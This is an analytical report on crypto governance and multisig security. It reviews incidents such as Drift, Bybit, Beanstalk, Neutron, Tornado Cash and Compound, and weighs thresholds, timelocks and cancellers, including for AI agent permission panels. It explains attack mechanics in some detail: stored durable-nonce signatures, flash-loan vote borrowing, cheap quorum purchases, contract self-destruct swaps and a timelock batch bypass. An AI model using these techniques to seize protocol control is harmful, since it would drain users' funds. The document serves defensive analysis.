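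If there was no earlier delay, Drift needed one. If there was, the replacement shows a gap in the rule that any change to a delay must wait out that delay. The rule protects only one account's settings, so a team can escape the delay without changing it by moving its powers to a new account with a delay of zero. To prevent this, the team can treat the move as a rule change, make it wait as long as any other, and check the new account's settings during the wait.

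### Signatures that did not expire

A signed Solana transaction must normally include a recent blockhash, which is a fingerprint of a recent block on the chain, and the network rejects the transaction once that block is too old. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) puts the limit at 60 to 90 seconds. A durable nonce replaces the blockhash with a value stored in a special account, so the signature stays valid until that value changes (Solana, *Durable Nonces*). This helps people who keep their keys on offline devices and can't sign and submit within a minute. But BlockSec notes that a signer who changes their mind can't withdraw the signature unless whoever controls the stored value changes it.

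This feature let the thieves keep both approvals private and choose when to use them. Without it, they would have had to submit each approval within about a minute of getting it, so the first would have been on the public ledger while they were still trying to get the second signer's approval.

Each of these signatures covered one exact transaction, so it was narrower than a saved "don't ask again" rule, but it was still a standing approval because it stayed valid long after the signer had stopped thinking about it. Replacing the council cancelled the first set of signatures, which is a good reason to tie approvals to a particular list of approvers and void them whenever the list changes.

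OtterSec had warned in February 2025, more than a year before the theft, that an attacker could collect non-expiring signatures from people who couldn't see what they were signing, and use them later. It recommended checking that no signer had a durable nonce account, then collecting signatures one at a time, waiting two minutes after each to look for anything unexpected on the ledger. Durable nonce accounts are public, so anyone watching could have seen the first two linked to Drift's council members nine days before the theft. This would have told them that a member might have signed something in advance, but not what it was.

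A draft proposal published on November 5, 2026, SIMD-0723, would end Solana's durable nonces no earlier than May 5, 2027, according to *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) links the draft to Drift, but the draft's stated aim is to simplify the rules that the network's software must follow. In 2022, a bug involving durable nonces stopped the whole network for about four and a half hours.

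Long-lived approvals would probably survive the removal of Solana's durable nonces, because the SIMD-0723 draft names two programs that could support delayed signing instead. Basis Desk's *Solana Considers Removing Durable Nonces in SIMD-0723* (2026) reports that Fireblocks, a company that holds cryptocurrency for institutions, prefers a design in which offline keys sign long-lived instructions for later submission. Teams that want approvals to expire will still have to write an expiry date into their own rules.

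### Four other thefts

Ronin, the bridge that served the game *Axie Infinity*, needed five of its nine validators (the computers that check and sign a network's transactions) to approve a withdrawal. In March 2022 thieves obtained the keys of four validators run by Sky Mavis, the game's developer. They got the fifth approval through the Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement had ended that December, but nobody had revoked the access. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't.

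Radiant Capital, a lending service that used a 3-of-11 multisig, lost about $50 million in October 2024. Malware on three developers' computers displayed a legitimate transaction while sending a different one to the devices that held their keys. The developers' signatures gave the thieves control of the lending contracts.

In February 2025, thieves deceived Bybit's signers without breaking into the signers' computers. They compromised the machine of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's multisig software, and altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) reports that the signers saw a routine transfer but authorized a replacement of the wallet's code, and that the thieves took more than $1.4 billion. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* notes that auditors had reviewed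 the wallet's contract but not the page the signers relied on.

Chainflip, a service for swapping assets between blockchains, split its key among 150 validators, any 100 of whom could sign together, and replaced the key every three days, according to the writer Molly White. It lost $12.6 million on November 21, 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarizes the company's explanation, some steps of which Chainflip is still confirming. A new validator had registered the day before with the minimum deposit. It never joined the active group, but it could connect to the other validators' machines, and it used a flaw in their networking software to copy their shares of the key.

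| Theft | Threshold | Loss | How the thieves got the approvals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5-of-9 | Over $600 million | Took four keys from one company, which could also sign for a fifth validator | None |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3-of-11 | About $50 million | Malware showed three signers a harmless transaction | None |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Three signatures | Over $1.4 billion | An altered web page showed signers a routine transfer | None |
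| Drift, April 2026 | 2-of-5 | $285–295 million | Misled two signers and stored their signatures | None |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100-of-150 | $12.6 million | Copied key shares through a flaw in shared software | None |

### How many independent judgments a threshold contains

At Drift, Radiant and Bybit, the approvers authorized something different from what they saw. A signature proves that a key signed a particular string of bytes. People can't read those bytes, so they rely on software to describe them. If all the signers rely on the same software, whoever controls it can mislead them all, and three signatures may protect against deception no better than one.

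At Ronin and Chainflip, the thieves used the keys themselves, so nobody was asked to approve anything. In each case the keys shared a weakness: one company controlled five of Ronin's approvals, and Chainflip's validators all ran the same networking software. Chainflip's 100-of-150 threshold would have been practically unbreakable if thieves had needed a separate way into each machine, but a flaw common to all of them made it only about as strong as that software. This kind of common-cause failure raised the risk of a 3-of-5 multisig almost tenfold in the earlier calculation.

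The number of separate deceptions or break-ins that an attacker needs is a better measure of security than the threshold. That number seems to have been one for Bybit and Chainflip. For Drift it was at most two, or one if the thieves fooled both signers in the same way.

European payment rules address a similar problem by requiring the code that authorizes an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* applies this idea to large cryptocurrency withdrawals. In its design, independent signers work out for themselves what the transaction's exact bytes will do, without relying on a display. Changes to a wallet's code go through a separate approval process, so nobody can pass one off as a payment.

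Drift plans a simpler safeguard for its relaunch, requiring signers to use dedicated devices and verify each transaction's contents outside the main signing page. The second check helps only if it is separate from the first, because two screens that get their description of the transaction from the same compromised server will show the same false description.

Blockaid sells an automated co-signer that simulates each transaction and refuses forbidden ones, such as a transfer of the administrator role to an unlisted address. The company argues that this would have stopped the Drift theft. That is plausible, since the program would have examined the transaction itself, but it is a vendor's reconstruction. Somebody also has to control changes to the co-signer's policies and override route.

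### Whether higher thresholds would have been enough

Blockaid also recommends 3-of-5 or 4-of-7 approval for services that hold more than $50 million, and Four Pillars lists Drift's low threshold among the causes of the theft. The Ronin thieves had exactly the five approvals they needed, so requiring a sixth from an unrelated organization might have stopped them. If Drift had required a third signer, the thieves would have had to fool one more person, who might have asked a colleague about a strange request.

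But the Drift thieves were good at getting signatures. Blockaid reports that only one of the five signers carried over to the new council. If so, at least three different keys signed for the thieves in about a week, though some of them may have belonged to the same people. The earlier calculation, in which a third signature cut the chance of failure almost twentyfold, assumed that each signer had only a 5% chance of being fooled. If six months of preparation raises that chance to 50%, a 2-of-5 multisig fails 81% of the time, a 3-of-5 fails half the time, and a 4-of-5 still fails 19% of the time.

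A higher threshold would have helped little at Bybit if the extra signers had used the same altered page, and Chainflip already required 100 signers. Radiant was vulnerable partly because any three of its 11 signers could approve a transaction. If each signer independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker can get three approvals 1.5% of the time with 11 signers, about thirteen times as often as with five.

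Blockaid acknowledges that extra signatures slow urgent changes, which tempts teams to add emergency routes that weaken the protection. It believes Drift chose two signatures and no delay for this reason.

### What a delay would have changed

With a 24-hour delay, the proposal to replace Drift's administrator would have been public for a day before it took effect. The delay would have started only when the proposal entered the queue, so the nine days since the first signatures would not have counted toward it. In the actual attack, Drift paused the program less than two and a half hours after the takeover. An equally fast response to the queued proposal would have come more than 21 hours before the change took effect.

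A queued proposal might have drawn a slower response than the theft on April 1, because it is only one line on a ledger, while the theft was moving hundreds of millions of dollars out of the exchange. Blockaid thinks a one-day delay would have left enough time to act, and Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours. Either delay helps only if somebody is watching, and Drift plans to pair its new delays with real-time alerts.

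A delay can also expose a disguised change. If Bybit's wallet had allowed immediate payments but delayed any code change by a day, the signers, who thought they were approving a transfer, would have expected the money to move immediately. When it didn't, they would have had a reason to investigate. They would have needed to check somewhere other than the altered page, which could have kept showing a routine transfer. The same delay would probably have helped Radiant, whose signers also handed over control without knowing it.

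Delays on permission changes would not have helped Ronin or Chainflip, because the thieves withdrew money with valid signatures, without changing any permissions. A delay on large withdrawals might have helped, but nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, so a two-day delay would have expired too early to stop it.

Chainflip was faster, and its timeline roughly shows how long a withdrawal delay would have needed to be. The first bitcoin left at 06:41 UTC. An automated warning followed eight minutes later, but the team was still testing that monitor, which had a history of false alarms, and nobody acted on the warning until 07:41. The thieves had emptied the Ethereum vault at 07:11. The team suspended the vault's contract at 10:00, so a three-hour delay would have been just long enough to save that money, though customers making large swaps would also have had to wait three hours.

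The vault itself would have had to enforce this delay, because the thieves signed their withdrawals outside Chainflip's network and could have ignored any waiting period in the validators' software. They took another 10.5 bitcoin at 11:24, about three hours after the team had replaced the keys, because the stolen key still worked on the Bitcoin vault.

Wormhole, a bridge the Drift thieves used to move assets to Ethereum, did hold up two of their transfers until late July. At the prices Drift used for its loss figures, the two transfers were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of what Drift's users lost.

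## Incident reports: votes bought, borrowed or misled

When token holders exercise the administrator's powers by voting, there are no signers to deceive, but an attacker can become a voter. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs. Half involved someone using a large holding of governance tokens, whether bought, borrowed or already owned. Nine involved deceiving voters or faults in the websites where they vote. When such an attack works, the result is quorum capture, in which one party has enough votes to pass changes that the others would reject.

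### Borrowed votes: Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and gave its depositors votes on changes to its code. On April 17, 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get about 80% of the votes, passed a proposal that handed over Beanstalk's assets, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues estimate the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

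The attacker used a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If any step fails, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, including the loan. Someone who borrows votes this way needs money only for fees and is never left holding tokens that are losing value. The earlier example assumed that votes cost money, so an outsider had to find $20 million to buy a majority.

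The ordinary waiting period did not apply because Beanstalk had an emergency function for quick repairs. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this function let a proposal take effect at once if 24 hours had passed since its submission and about two-thirds of the votes supported it. The attacker submitted the proposal, waited a day, and then borrowed the votes. During the wait, the proposal still looked as if it might never pass. GitHub's deployment timer has the same weakness. A delay after the vote would not have stopped the attacker from borrowing votes, but it would have kept the approved proposal public while somebody could still cancel it.

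Voters who read the proposal during those 24 hours would have learned little. The attacker had presented it as a donation to Ukraine. According to Wango and colleagues, the attacker had also worked out the program's address in advance, pointed the proposal to it, and put the code there only during the attack. The empty address was still a good reason to reject the proposal. Beanstalk later added a multisig so that people would have to approve changes.

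### Bought votes: Neutron

Neutron, a blockchain that hosted several financial applications, went into maintenance mode in June 2026. In September someone submitted a proposal there called "AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment with AI in blockchain governance. According to *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026), the proposal contained 11 commands that could change the administrators of two applications, Astroport and Drop. The applications had their own multisig, but a vote of the whole chain could override it.

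About an hour before voting ended, the attacker uploaded a program with a function for withdrawing everything. About 11 minutes before the count, the attacker bought 31.62 million of Neutron's NTRN tokens for $20,199 and staked them. Staking means depositing tokens to help secure the network, and on Neutron it also gives the depositor votes. The proposal passed, and the attacker then switched ten contracts to the new program and emptied them. Antipov puts the active phase at about 24 minutes. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026) describes the proposal as expedited, so this attacker, like Beanstalk's, used a fast route.

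The security company GoPlus estimated that all the NTRN staked at the time was worth about $113,000, while its votes could control about $9.4 million. The last-minute purchase cost less than a fifth of the $113,000, so the attacker must have already held other votes or met very little opposition.

The attacker was unable to keep most of the money. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) puts the initial loss at $9.5 million and reports that a pause on Neutron trapped about $5 million of it. The attacker had moved some of the rest to Cosmos Hub, a neighboring blockchain, whose validators then stopped their entire network for almost 25 hours. This secured about 1.2 million ATOM, the network's token, worth more than $2.2 million, which the validators moved to a multisig so that they could return it. (*Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million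 to governance attack*, by White, gives a figure of 1.73 million ATOM, which conflicts with Antipov's exact count of 1,227,121.) Another $300,000 was waiting in a swapping service that planned to refund it. The attacker got away with $1.8 million, almost 90 times the cost of the tokens used in the attack.

A one-day delay on changes of administrator would have held up 11 commands. There was no such delay, and the validators made every user of Cosmos Hub wait a day, although nobody had attacked that network.

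### Misled votes: Tornado Cash

In May 2023 an attacker took over the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, with a proposal that honest voters supported. The attacker bought some of the service's TORN tokens, copied a proposal that voters had already accepted, and told them the new one worked the same way. According to the security company Neodyme, the copy contained one addition, a self-destruct function. After the vote, the attacker used it to delete the approved program, put a different program at the same address, and withdrew TORN tokens that the DAO controlled.

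The voters had approved an instruction to run whatever program was at that address. A timelock that labels each change with a code computed from its contents would not have caught the swap if those contents included only the address. To prevent the swap, the voting software could record a fingerprint of the program itself when voting starts and refuse to run anything that doesn't match. Reviewers also have to check whether the program calls other programs that somebody can replace, such as upgradeable contracts.

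Even voters who understand a proposal may not vote the way they intend. From April to August 2021, a fault in Tally, a website that many DAOs use for voting, recorded votes against proposals as votes in favor. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that this changed a result. The fault lasted almost four months because voters couldn't easily read the transactions they were signing. They also couldn't correct a vote after casting it.

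### A less certain case: Hifi Finance

EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relays an account from a blockchain researcher known as Spreek, who says an attacker captured the DAO of Hifi Finance, a lending service, in October 2026. Somebody used four transfers, funded through Tornado Cash, in a last-minute vote that gave the attacker control. The attacker then created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral moved out. The claim that this was a capture rests on one researcher, so it is weaker evidence than the Neutron case.

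Hifi had been vulnerable for some time. When Feichtinger and colleagues measured it in March 2024, holders voted with an average of 2% of all its tokens. Three holders each had more tokens than the total delegated for voting, and no guardian could cancel a proposal. The rules required a wait of almost two days before voting, five days of voting and two days in a timelock. If those rules still applied in 2026, the takeover was public for more than a week without anyone stopping it.

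### Why an unchanged quorum gets cheaper

A quorum is usually a number of tokens, so the cost of meeting it depends on their price. In March 2026, the lending service Moonwell required 40 million votes, and its MFAM tokens traded at $0.000025 each, so the quorum was worth $1,000. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* reports that an attacker bought just over 40 million tokens to support a proposal that would have handed over control of Moonwell's lending markets on one blockchain. The attacker paid $1,808 rather than about $1,000 probably because such a large purchase pushed up the price.

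The markets held about $1.08 million, almost 600 times what the attacker had spent. Users' deposits don't lose value just because the governance token does, so an attack can become much cheaper while the reward stays high. Meeting the quorum does not guarantee that a proposal will pass. According to the exchange MEXC, two-thirds of the votes cast were against the proposal by March 26, the day before voting closed.

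That opposition matters because a quorum is only the minimum number of votes an attacker needs. If holders of 200 million tokens reliably vote against bad proposals, an attacker needs more than 200 million votes. If those holders stop voting, 40 million are enough. Token price and turnout often fall together as a project declines. Even with the rules unchanged, a 90% fall in price and an 80% fall in the number of votes needed make the attack 98% cheaper.

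Turnout is often low. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, holders voted with an average of only 5% of all tokens. Synthetify, the DAO whose attacker tested its voters with spam proposals, had been inactive for ten months when it lost its funds. A project that is winding down should therefore return deposits or reduce the powers that votes control before its voters leave.

Low turnout can also change who runs a project, even with no reported vote buying. In June 2026, a vote with few participants put a new group in charge of Abracadabra, a stablecoin project. The next month, wallets controlled by the project moved about $8.3 million without explanation, according to White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*. Two wallets voted on the later proposal to shut the project down.

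Attackers also target projects that are not in decline. In July 2026 an attacker spent about $4 million on BONK tokens, passed a proposal, and took about $20.5 million from the treasury of Bonk DAO, according to Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026). The stolen tokens were also BONK, so Feichtinger and colleagues' test for a profitable attack would not have counted them, because it excludes a DAO's own tokens. The attacker may have had to sell them at a much lower price, but would have made a profit even at a quarter of the $20.5 million.

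### Defenses and their limits

#### Counting votes at an earlier date

Compound counts only the tokens that people held when voting started. This prevents voting with flash loans, which must be repaid within a single transaction. The same rule would have made Neutron's attacker buy tokens before voting opened instead of 11 minutes before it closed. But attackers who write their own proposals can buy tokens before balances are recorded. Moonwell recorded balances in advance, and its attacker had already bought enough tokens by then.

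The same rule protected Indexed Finance, a portfolio service, by accident in November 2023. After one failed attack, its community proposed permanently locking the DAO's remaining assets. A day later, a second attacker with enough tokens to win a vote proposed taking control of them. The attacker couldn't use those tokens to vote on the community's proposal, because voting on it had already begun, and that proposal would take effect first. Both sides preferred a deal, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000.

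#### A delay before voting opens

If a DAO records balances as soon as someone makes a proposal, its members can't respond by delegating unused tokens. Some DAOs in Feichtinger and colleagues' sample waited only one block, about 12 seconds, which stops a flash loan but gives people no time to act. Compound waited almost two days. An attacker can also use that time to buy more tokens, so the delay helps only if enough honest holders notice the proposal and have tokens to delegate.

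#### Locked tokens

On the exchange Curve, people get votes by locking up tokens for up to four years. A thousand tokens locked for four years carry as many votes as 4,000 locked for one, and the votes decline as the lock nears its end. Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting.

A lock also keeps an attacker from selling before the price falls. In the earlier example, an outsider who spent $20 million on votes to take a $15 million treasury could sell the tokens afterwards and still profit. If the tokens were locked and became worthless, the outsider would lose $5 million overall. The lock would not have deterred Neutron's attacker, who would have made a large profit even if the tokens had become worthless.

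Wango and colleagues propose weighting votes by how many tokens each person held in the past. If voting power were the average balance over 30 days, tokens bought yesterday would carry a thirtieth of their normal weight. An attacker could still get full weight by holding tokens for a month. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, and long-standing holders would gain influence.

#### Quorums that rise with the stakes

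A DAO can require more votes for a proposal that moves more money or grants more power. Someone must then classify each proposal correctly, which is difficult when its author is hiding what it does. A high quorum can also block repairs. If 5% of tokens usually vote, a 10% quorum stops nearly every proposal, including one to lower the quorum.

Sometimes the votes are worth too little compared with what they control. On Neutron, buying a quorum equal to all the staked tokens would have cost about $113,000 at the market price, little more than 1% of the value the vote controlled. A project in that position has to limit what a vote can do. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest restricting it to a few settings, or capping how much of the treasury one proposal can spend. There should also be a cap on total spending over a set period, because an attacker who can pass one proposal after another, as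 Synthetify's did, could split a large theft among them.

#### Cancellers and objection periods

Nobody can cancel a change that takes effect the moment it passes. AMBCrypto reports that in June 2026 an attacker who had gained a majority of the votes in Token of Power, a small DAO, made, passed and executed a proposal in one transaction. The attacker created 10 billion new tokens and sold them for about $1.58 million, according to The Defiant's *Attacker Mints 10 Billion TOP Tokens Through Governance Takeover*. Blockaid lists instant execution among the causes of the Bonk DAO theft.

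A canceller must also have authority over the vote. The multisig at Neutron's applications lacked it, because the chain's vote could replace the administrators that the multisig protected. Someone must also use the power to cancel. During the first attack on Indexed Finance, the attacker sold his tokens before voting ended, so the DAO's rules let anyone cancel the proposal. Nobody did, and it failed only because slightly more people voted against it than for it. A named group is less likely to neglect the job, but Feichtinger and colleagues warn that such a group can also block every decision it dislikes.

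Lido, another DAO, adds an objection period after the main vote, during which people may vote against a proposal or withdraw their support but not add support. This gives opponents time to respond to a last-minute purchase like Neutron's. They still need enough votes to defeat the proposal, so the period does little for a DAO whose honest members have stopped voting.

### Approval panels without tokens

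A company that uses a panel to approve its agents' permissions has no votes for sale, so flash loans, token prices and locks don't matter. It can still lose control of the panel if members are absent, if one faction fills the seats, or if everyone relies on a misleading summary.

Suppose a panel has nine members and decides by a majority of those who respond, with a minimum of three responses. Expanding an agent's permissions takes five approvals if everyone responds, but only two if three respond. An attacker could learn who responds by sending harmless requests first, as Synthetify's attacker did. If the rule always requires five approvals, a missing response counts as a no, and low turnout no longer helps the attacker. Legitimate requests also have to wait for absent members under this rule, so the company should replace people who stop responding instead of lowering the threshold.

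A manager may be able to appoint a friendly colleague to the panel just before a decision, even though nobody can buy a seat. To prevent this, the company can adapt the rule of counting votes as of an earlier date and let only people who were members when the request arrived decide on it. If a member leaves before the decision, the approvals should lapse and the request should start again. To stop a manager from filling the panel slowly over a year, the company also needs to divide the right to appoint members, so that the team that wants more access for its agent can't choose most of the panel.

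The Tornado Cash case applies most directly to agent permissions. A panel might let an agent use an outside tool after reading a one-page description of it. If the permission identifies the tool only by its web address, the tool's owner can change what it does the next day, and the permission will still apply. The panel should approve a particular version, have the enforcing software confirm that version each time the agent uses the tool, and require a new decision when it changes. At least one member should also examine the permission change itself, without relying on the requester's description, whether the requester is a colleague or the agent.

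## Incident reports: delays that helped, were bypassed or blocked repairs

In most of the thefts described so far, changes took effect immediately, so they provide little evidence about how well delays work. Compound, however, had a two-day timelock in July 2024, when its voters approved a payment of about $24 million that many of its delegates regarded as an attack.

### A disputed payment at Compound

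In May 2024, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys first asked Compound to invest 92,000 of its COMP tokens in a fund they ran. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, noticed that five wallets had suddenly given one new delegate 228,000 votes, using tokens that all came from the same exchange. The delegate then had 325,333 votes, or 81% of the quorum. Voters rejected the May proposal and another in mid-July. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, suggests that the July proposal may have been bait to find out how many votes the opponents could gather.

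The third attempt, Proposal 289 on July 24, was for 499,000 COMP. It would send the tokens to a new contract and permit the Golden Boys' multisig to invest them (Compound, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024). The proposers presented the contract as a safeguard because the multisig would need the voters' permission to invest or withdraw. But alextnetto.eth and colleagues point out that the tokens would come back only if the multisig cooperated, and until then the multisig would decide who voted with the tokens.

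The proposal passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). The payment could go out two days later, and Compound had no separate party that could cancel it.

About an hour after the vote, a delegate called Arr00 submitted a counterproposal. It would have given a multisig run by Compound's community control of the timelock, so that the multisig could install voting software that ignored the votes of the delegate behind Proposal 289. The counterproposal was too slow to stop the payment, because it needed about two days before voting, three days of voting and two days in the timelock, while the payment had only the two-day timelock left.

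The 48-hour timelock was still just long enough to keep the Golden Boys from using the payment to vote against a counterproposal. Compound records voters' balances when voting opens, which was 13,140 blocks, or about 44 hours, after a proposal's submission. Even if the Golden Boys had queued the payment immediately, Compound would have recorded balances for the counterproposal about three hours before they could receive the 499,000 COMP. With a 24-hour timelock, they could have voted with the new tokens. alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimated that the payment would raise the group's votes from 6% of all COMP to 11%, or about 1.1 million, far more than the opponents had just gathered.

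The opponents might still have lost, since they needed almost 50,000 more votes than in the first round, but Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 before the outcome was decided. On July 29, Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, had offered to develop a product that would pay 30% of Compound's current and future reserves to people who staked COMP, if Humpy cancelled the proposal by the end of the day. Otherwise, the counterproposal would go ahead.

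OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* describes this as safeguarding $24 million. The treasury kept its tokens, but in return the opponents promised future income to all stakers, including Humpy. The delay gave the opponents bargaining power, much as the order of two votes had at Indexed Finance. Compound also had early warning. Lewellen raised the alarm in May, more than two months before the vote, but he had no power to cancel anything.

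### Cancellers whose powers lapse

Compound's first voting system had included a guardian who could cancel any proposal before it took effect, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2020). After Proposal 289, voters gave a similar power to the community multisig, which could already pause parts of the service (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025, *Formalizing the Community Multisig*).

The new power had an expiry date so that the multisig could not keep it indefinitely without the voters' consent. It expired on February 17, 2025, and the proposal to renew it came more than five weeks later, on March 26. The next renewal proposal, on September 11, also came after the power had lapsed. During both gaps, a repeat of Proposal 289 would still have been delayed by the timelock, but the multisig could not have cancelled it. In February 2026, seven months before the next expiry, Compound Foundation's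 *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended the power to February 2030.

A four-year term makes another accidental gap less likely, but voters who come to distrust the multisig may have to remove it through a proposal, which the multisig could cancel. A shorter term with an automatic reminder, or a rule that nobody may queue changes while there is no canceller, would address the gap without such a long appointment.

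ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, added safeguards before it suffered an attack. Its voters could already cancel a queued change, but only by passing another proposal, which had to go through the same process as the malicious proposal and so would probably take effect too late. As a stopgap, the DAO delegated 3.8 million tokens to a contract that could only vote against proposals. It then set up a security council that could cancel queued changes through a veto contract. The contract holds the proposer role in ENS's timelock, which includes the right to cancel, but it lets the council only cancel.

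### Delays that attackers could avoid

In 2019, MakerDAO, which issued the stablecoin Dai, had timelock software with the delay set to zero. The developer Micah Zoltu warned that year that anyone with enough votes could pass a malicious change and carry it out immediately. MakerDAO later introduced a delay. But waiting is risky in an emergency. In March 2020, collateral prices crashed and bidders won some auctions of users' collateral with bids of zero, so MakerDAO needed to change its rules quickly.

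UPCX, a payments project, delayed proposals by seven days and users' withdrawals by 24 to 72 hours, but neither delay applied to its administrators. On April 1, 2025, a thief used one compromised administrator wallet to replace a contract's code, according to Wango and colleagues. The new code skipped the withdrawal delay, and the thief took 18.4 million UPC tokens, worth about $70 million, in a single transaction. UPCX then required 5-of-9 approval for administrators' actions.

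The seven-day delay was irrelevant to the theft because a single key gave immediate access to UPCX's most powerful permission. Anyone checking a protocol's protection has to find the fastest route to that kind of permission, because an attacker will look for it too.

#### A timelock that could approve its own bypass

In August 2021, a security researcher found a flaw in OpenZeppelin's timelock that let some accounts remove the delay. When the timelock ran several commands as a batch, it checked only afterwards that the batch had been queued and had waited long enough. A failed check would reverse everything the batch had done, so this order seemed safe.

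OpenZeppelin's timelock ran a batch of commands before checking that the batch was ready. Because the timelock was its own administrator, those commands could change the timelock itself. An account with the executor role could submit a batch that had never been queued, with commands to set the minimum delay to zero, give the attacker the proposer role, and then queue that same batch. The batch would then pass the check. OpenZeppelin fixed this by also checking before the batch runs.

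OpenZeppelin found 316 copies of the timelock in use on five blockchains. Nine let anyone act as executor, so anyone could have taken control of them. Another 38 had an executor that OpenZeppelin did not consider trustworthy enough. None of the nine held assets at risk, and the company found no malicious use of the flaw. The timelock's code had been public since November 2020, and automated tests had run every line of it.

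OpenZeppelin found only one use of the flaw, and it was defensive. The team behind one of the nine used it to take the executor role away from the public immediately, because the timelock delayed reductions in permissions like any other change. A separate account that could suspend executors, but not appoint them, would have let the team do this openly. A dishonest team could also have used the flaw to skip the notice it owed its users, so even the 236 copies in the lowest risk category offered users no reliable delay until their owners replaced them.

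### A repair that took nine days

Compound pays COMP tokens to people who lend and borrow through it. Proposal 62, which took effect on September 29, 2021, changed how it divided those tokens, but the new code had a bug that let some users claim far too many. Within hours they had taken about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said the loss could not exceed 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million.

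Nobody could turn the payments off. NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug* reports that the pause guardian's powers didn't cover them and that Leshner said any change needed a seven-day governance process. The process was meant to stop people from rushing in malicious code, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, but it also applied to the repair.

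The team first proposed switching off rewards temporarily, in Proposal 63, but cancelled it on October 6 in favor of Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without making claims fail. Other companies' software depended on being able to submit claims. Proposal 64 passed with 1,037,107 votes in favor and none against and took effect on October 8, according to Compound's digest.

According to Tally's newsletter, users returned about 163,000 COMP, and about 190,000 COMP, worth some $60 million, was permanently lost. The total of 353,000 is well above Leshner's ceiling, probably because more tokens flowed in from a second contract, which held most of the rewards, while the repair was pending.

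If the count is right, slightly more than half of the tokens went out after the first reports. They were worth roughly $58 million, or about $270,000 for each hour of the nine days, far above the level at which the earlier formula gives a best delay of zero. The other half had gone within hours, so even a 24-hour emergency vote would have been too late to save them, and only an immediate pause could have saved most of the money.

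The timelock accounted for two of the seven days. Without it, the repair would still have taken five days, two before voting and three for the vote itself. The delay that people blamed for the loss was therefore the whole approval process, and a protocol that wants faster repairs gains little by shortening only the timelock.

Proposal 62 had gone through the same process, which gave people about a week to read the code before it took effect, but reviewers missed the bug. It was an honest mistake that looked reasonable to them, and more time helps only if somebody uses it to test the change.

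### Contracts that nobody can change

On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned people to stop relying on a piece of cryptography called BN254. Tornado Cash uses BN254 in the proofs that let users withdraw a deposit without revealing which deposit is theirs. Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, thought there was a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash with one forged proof. White reports that the foundation did not explain the weakness. According to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026), the foundation considered Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe.

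Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, in contracts that nobody can change, so the delay on any repair is effectively infinite. The foundation could only advise users to withdraw over the coming weeks, without panicking or rushing. That advice protects users who read it and still have what they need to withdraw. Everyone else's money remains exposed to the weakness.

The same rigidity had protected depositors in May 2023, when an attacker captured Tornado Cash's votes. The attacker took tokens belonging to the DAO but could not rewrite the contracts that held users' deposits. Making a contract unchangeable protects it from a stolen key or a captured vote, but also prevents anyone from fixing a flaw in its design. Its builders must assume that they have made no serious mistake and that no later discovery will undermine a choice that was reasonable at the time, as BN254 was for years.

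### How long a delay the incidents called for

Compound's published rules show that waits can vary widely within one protocol, and two smaller projects show that a headline figure can be incomplete.

| Protocol and date | What the wait covers | Length | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound, 2024 | Settings, new markets, new functions and treasury payments | Two days before voting, three of voting, two in a timelock | The community multisig, since the Proposal 289 dispute |
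| Compound on other blockchains, 2023 | Changes to its markets there | The wait above, then a second one | Nobody during the second wait |
| Hifi Finance, 2024 | Changes approved by vote | Almost two days before voting, five of voting, two in a timelock | No guardian |
| UPCX, before April 2025 | Changes approved by vote, but no administrators' actions | Seven days | Not relevant to the theft, which skipped the wait |

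Compound's rules deliberately include a second wait on the other blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2023) warned that Compound would have no way to stop a faulty or malicious change during this wait. Compound answered that opponents could cancel the change during the first wait, and that it considered the proposal already passed by the second. Users can still withdraw during the second wait, but anyone who spots a mistake then can only warn them.

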